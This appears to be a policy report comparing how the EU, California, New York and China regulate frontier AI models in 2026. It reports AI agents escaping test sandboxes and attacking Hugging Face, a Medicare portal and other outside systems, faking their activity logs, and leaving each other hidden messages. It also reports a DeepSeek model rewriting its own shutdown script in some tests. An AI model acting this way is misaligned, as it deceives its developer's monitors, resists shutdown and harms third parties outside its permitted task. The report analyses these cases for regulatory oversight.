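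Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer take measures to comply with the Act, or add safeguards against a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also request that the developer restrict the availability of the model, withdraw it (stop supplying it) or recall it (disable it for people who already have it). Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined, so the effect is close to that of an order.

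*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer, which can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in an evening.

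These powers do not include approving models before release. A developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for a reply, and the AI Office does not certify that a model is safe. If the Office disagrees with a model report, it has to use its ordinary powers, probably after customers already have the model.

### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras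 cartas del AI Act* (2026). In the safety requests, the Office asked how developers protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

The Commission then sharpened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously talked about recalls in connection with specific incidents.

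On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. One case was the break-in at Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations.

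It is unclear how much of this was new in October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been referring to them. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies.

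By early December the Commission had announced no fine, no restriction on a model and no formal evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a short time for the Commission, which took about two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

In 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, 高 reports. It didn't postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

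### The incident OpenAI did not report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not report a case from May 2026 in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside security researchers revealed that case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

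A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares says the Act required one, but this is less certain. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and as Euractiv notes, it isn't clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI also left out a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. That reading favors OpenAI, but the Commission hasn't published a decision that rules it out.

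A larger dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission says that the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This fits the notification rule, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models. But the Act also excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer has not released. Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies.

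The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it may not apply when an escaped agent attacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, and the escapes were accidents.

The Hugging Face case may be easier than the next one because OpenAI released one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public that same month. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If a model escapes and its developer then scraps it, the Commission would be asserting power over a model that never became a product. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares about a related problem: a developer facing a restriction can say that it has shut the model down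 and switched to another.

The Code partly avoids this problem, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to assess risks throughout development and to report incidents. The Office could ask whether they kept those promises without first settling how far the Act applies, but it could fine them only for breaching the Act.

### Mythos 5 arrived three months late

The EU did not get early access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models. On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released the model to its partners in June, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted the delay. BDM's *Après cinq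 mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The access came from negotiation, which Regnier called "constructive engagement". It went to ENISA, which defends networks, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act. The Commission had no legal power to demand access for most of the talks, because Article 92 took effect only in August.

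The Office might have a stronger case now, because Article 92 gives access to the model, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the European public. The Office could plausibly demand a version without the hacking safeguards. It would be harder to demand access to Mythos 5.1 on the basis of that version's own release, since Anthropic first offered it only to American organisations. Even a successful demand would probably take longer than the interval between versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, and 5.2 about ten weeks after that.

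### Too few people

The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has to read every framework and model report, follow up incidents and be ready to test models from any developer over the threshold. AISI, which does not enforce any rules, had about 100 technical experts by March 2026.

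Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the necessary powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. He had earlier complained, 高 reports, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". OpenAI did also notify the Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded further criticism in October of how slowly the Commission was enforcing the rules. Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, considers the information requests a necessary but insufficient first step.

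The Commission responds that it has "everything in place". The unit also has help from outside, as the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, can hire independent experts for evaluations, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Requests for information leave most of the work to the developer, so a small team can question 30 companies at once.

This is a fair answer for paperwork but a poor one for testing. Judging whether a company's hacking tests were sound takes people who could have run those tests, and AISI and the companies want to hire the same people. Outside experts can help with a single evaluation, but someone in the Office still has to know what to ask them for. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful tool for the staff time it takes, since an employee can tell a small team where to look.

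### Too much delay

Some companies say the rules are too restrictive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. Meta's Joel Kaplan warned that the Code of Practice would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe.

Some AI products have reached Europeans late or not at all. In 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images that same year, amid a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data. Both decisions came before the model duties took effect. It is difficult to tell whether Article 55 has delayed any launch since then, because companies seldom give a single reason for releasing a model later in Europe and can easily blame regulation.

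The Act's design also limits how long it can delay a release. It imposes no waiting period after notification, and the Code lets companies submit the full model report after launch. Testing takes time, but the companies that signed the Code say they test their frontier models before release anyway. The American export control caused the longest known interruption to Europeans' use of Fable 5.

Virkkunen replies that well-designed rules build the trust innovation depends on, a claim that is hard to test. The companies have a better point about uncertainty, since they still don't know which incidents they must report or whether the Office can act on a model in development. Clear guidance on both would help them without reducing safety much. It would also help the Office, which now has to argue about the extent of its powers before it can ask what went wrong.

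## The California and New York frontier AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new model, whereas developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice send theirs to the AI Office. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53 and takes effect a year later. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Neither law gives the state access to a model before its release or a right to test it, so officials can only compare what a developer published with what it did.

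### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order and ten times the EU's. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

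Most of the duties fall on large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and have to publish only a basic report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if so. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days.

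The law treats a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

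The developer decides what to promise in its framework. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law doesn't require red-teaming or independent audits, and doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. Its force comes mainly from the requirement that large developers "comply" with their own frameworks. A large developer that has promised outside testing at a certain level of risk breaks the law if it skips the test.

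A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to outside partners counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 was therefore probably due when it previewed the model to about 20 partners, 13 days before the public release. But because a developer can wait until deployment to publish, California is not guaranteed any advance notice.

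### Internal use, incidents and records

SB 53 comes closest to advance notice in its rule on internal use. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could describe a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A developer that does no assessment has no summary to send, although it might be breaking its own framework.

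Every frontier developer, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. There are four kinds:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or tampering with or copying them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

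A foreign intelligence agency could therefore steal the weights of a developer's best model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law.

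SB 53 requires little record retention. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law contains no general duty to keep test results or logs of what a model did, whereas the EU requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

California has no right of inspection, so it depends heavily on employees to report what they know. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also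 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An infrastructure engineer who notices that an agent has reached the internet may well fall outside the definition, and would then have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

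Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and can do so over a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of revenue.

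### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical.

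The main difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law. The original bill would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, developers report to the new office instead. The attorney general can still enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

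| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Public documents | Framework, and a report by release | Same |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
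| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add detail by regulation | Very limited | Broad |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| State access to models before release | None | None |

The New York penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which adds that private citizens cannot sue under the law.

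New York's power to write regulations may matter more than its higher fines. The new office could specify what an incident report must contain, or what counts as deceiving a developer, without waiting for legislators. It probably could not drop the requirement of death or injury, because the statute contains it. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

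### Can the state check what developers publish?

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of SB 53 by a group led by Scott Singer. The title refers to the idea behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. The hope is to learn enough about the risks to write better rules later.

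The laws' provisions for verifying compliance are underdeveloped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the California law took effect that the law had "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For example, officials can read that a developer's hacking test found low risk, but they cannot rerun the test.

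Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify decisions the state faces now, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Their advice may have some influence because one of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

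Better evaluators would help only if developers gave them access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the company limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the problem. A state would most need answers to those questions to judge whether a developer had followed its framework.

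Mandatory audits would address this more directly. A draft of SB 53 required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. An earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 has much the same focus.

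The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason not to write a particular hacking test into a statute, since the test might be obsolete within a year. The argument against requiring audits is weaker, because an auditor can check whether a company is keeping the commitments in its current framework.

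### A complaint about a framework, and a lawsuit

The first public test of the duty to comply came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said that its safety report for the model had clarified the meaning (Nolan, 2026).

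Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that the allegation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute exposed a problem with SB 53, whoever was right. The law lets developers write their own standards, which gives them some reason to be vague because vague promises are harder to break.

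California Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

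California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Both are general legal claims that do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. California has not announced a penalty under SB 53.

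According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during an investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint describes the company's other answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun, but if they are accurate, the state has not obtained a full account even with a subpoena.

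Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports California has received under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined figures. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

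### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency office, told the same hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so deception was the only one of the four kinds of incident that could apply.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the conditions in that definition and finds it uncertain whether the incident met each one. The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but in July it wasn't publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they did.

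The second is that this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and had not designed the test to see whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company, so the law's exclusion for such evaluations probably doesn't apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

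The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires the deception to have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion worth of property.

Evidence that came out later strengthens the case for a report. By late August it was known that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded control, two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names. A report was therefore arguably due, though a developer could still say in good faith that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased.

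If California's reporting duty applied and the 15 days ran from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, the deadline was 5 August. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 24 July. The report would have gone to a state office. Neither reporting duty would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, which had detected the attack on its own.

A report might also have contained very little, because the form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list other things investigators would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs.

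### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The breach had only minor effects, so it almost certainly falls outside the three kinds of incident that involve injury or catastrophic harm. It would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and nothing made public so far establishes that.

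Under SB 53, even a reportable incident would not have led to a warning for Australia. OpenAI would have had to notify California within 15 days of discovering the incident. The law lets California pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. It does not mention foreign governments or the organisation that was attacked, which most needs to change its passwords and check its records.

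### Harm before release

OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on that model, because nobody outside the company had access to it. A report at release would have come after the attack. If OpenAI had scrapped the model, no report would have been due.

Arnold and Llerena expect this to happen again, because developers may keep their strongest models internal for longer as those models speed up in-house research. SB 53's incident rules cover unreleased models, but only after severe harm or a hard-to-prove deception. Its quarterly summaries also cover unreleased models, but not necessarily individual escapes. If an agent attacks a stranger's server and does modest damage, the developer might not have to report it under either requirement.

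Under one proposal, developers would report regularly on unreleased models, with minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company couldn't avoid reporting risks by not looking for them. Developers would also report unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, and agencies could investigate further. To limit the burden, most reports could be brief and wait until the developer has dealt with the immediate problem.

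OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare portal case, but it might miss the one in which agents took over a German website to exchange messages, if no confidential information was at risk. It would also not address stolen weights.

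The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable point, since hundreds of trivial reports could make a serious one easy to miss. But if one company had 80 losses of control and filed a short notice for each, a small office could read them all in a week.

### The federal attempt to override the states

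The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might override state AI laws, and 24 state attorneys general objected in a joint letter that December (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)). Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation the same month. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

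An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override one, but some of its 2026 bills would leave stronger state laws in place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. So far, federal opposition has not stopped other states from pursuing similar laws. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition of a critical safety incident, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

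## China's filing and security assessment before public release

Chinese officials can keep many AI services from opening to the public until they have reviewed them. Neither California nor New York has this power. The rule comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process, according to the regulator's latest notice from the public register, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

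### Filing, algorithm filing and registration

A draft of the Measures would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Article 17 of the final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot open to anyone would normally qualify, since its answers can influence what people think.

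Article 17 also refers to algorithm filing, a separate and older procedure. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick short videos, and 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images. A provider describes its algorithm in an online system no later than ten working days after the service starts. Algorithm filing therefore informs the regulator how a service works but, unlike generative AI filing, doesn't determine whether the service may open.

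An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed just needs to be registered with the local internet regulator. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and features had been registered this way.

### From the provincial office to the public register

In practice, a company waits for a filing number before it launches, so the filing procedure works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests only putting something on record. The Measures give little detail about the steps, which come mostly from the regulator's practice.

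A start-up in Hangzhou, for example, would begin at the Zhejiang provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. It submits an application form, its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model with its own questions. If the answers aren't good enough, the start-up has to fix the model and try again. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the application to the central office in Beijing for a second review and the final decision. A successful service gets a number and an entry in the register, and has to display the model's name and number prominently. The register lists only successful applications, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants failed or gave up.

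City officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that the average filing time there had fallen to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The city had started guiding applicants individually, and it had 216 filed models, the most in the country. Applicants elsewhere may well wait longer. Even two months is twice the maximum period for government access under the American order of June 2026.

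The register is growing faster. It gained 446 services in 2025 and stood at 748 at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It gained 497 more in the first ten months of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counted 48 in January and February. The register added 133 in September and October, or more than two a day.

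### The question banks and pass marks

The test rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so an applicant has little reason to ignore it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the English translation of the standard, lists 31 types of risk. The provider writes three question banks, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples from them.

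| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't pass the content test by putting a filter between the model and the user.

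The must-answer question bank covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without it, a cautious developer could pass the assessment by making the model refuse anything political. For instance, a model might have to refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the state, but explain how the National People's Congress works. The content of its answers also matters, because harming the "national image" is one of the 31 risks.

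Providers also may not use a website or dataset for training if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of such content.

### A chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these results:

| Test | Result | Rate | Outcome |
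|---|---|---|---|
| Content, checked by people | 62 bad answers in 1,000 | 93.8% clean | Pass |
| Content, checked by software | 81 bad answers in 1,000 | 91.9% clean | Pass |
| Must refuse | Refuses 291 of 300 | 97% | Pass |
| Must answer | Refuses 18 of 300 | 6% | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it has to pass every test, and it may refuse at most 15 of the 300 must-answer questions. The company retrains it to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 of those questions, but it refuses 283 of the questions it should refuse, and the minimum is 285, so it fails again.

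Chance can decide whether a model close to the pass mark passes. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of such questions overall would still pass on more than a quarter of random samples of 300. A company that fails narrowly could test again on a new sample and might pass, which is one reason the officials' own test is useful.

The 90% mark also shows that the standard is about harms like insults, which are a nuisance if they appear in one answer out of ten. The mark would be too low for any sensible test of whether a model helps with pathogens, because a model that gave working help one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

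### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". They include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity, which many other countries restrict. Another nine concern discrimination. The rest cover harm to people's rights, inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, and commercial violations such as copyright infringement.

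None of them measures whether a model can break into a network, help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Some could cover dangerous answers, since instructions for a weapon would presumably count as illegal content, but judging answers to a question bank is a poor way to find out what a model can do. The standard also calls for providers to audit their software for vulnerabilities and check the model for hidden backdoors, but this mostly protects the provider and its users rather than the people a model might attack.

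In a September article in the Cyberspace Administration's own journal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to political and ideological security first among six AI risks, but also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chinese authorities started building a new safety benchmark for large models in July, but the concerns behind it are data leaks and hallucinations, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark* (Chen, 2026).

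The most detailed tests for extreme risks are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when to release a model's weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. The company will test each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will do so without the filters on its servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those filters. In each area it compares the model with the best open and closed models available:

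- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek can release them under its standard procedures.
- L2 models at least match the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. They need safeguards, tests without filters and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek can release the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee has to approve.

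The policy draws on a risk framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organization Concordia AI. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

This is closer to what AISI tests for than anything in the filing rules. But DeepSeek does its own assessment, sets no fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models. Its standard also becomes less strict whenever a rival releases a stronger model, as with Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

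### Logs and penalties

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run online services to keep network logs for at least six months, much longer than Anthropic's 30 days. The two periods aren't directly comparable, though, because a network log doesn't necessarily contain the full text of a conversation. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal must act against the user, keep a record and report it. Under the standard, providers should also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. Logs of this kind can be used to identify dissidents as well as hackers.

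The standard also requires phones that run models locally to keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them. This partly solves the problem that a developer normally sees no traffic from a model on someone else's device. Seven such phone services filed in July and August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

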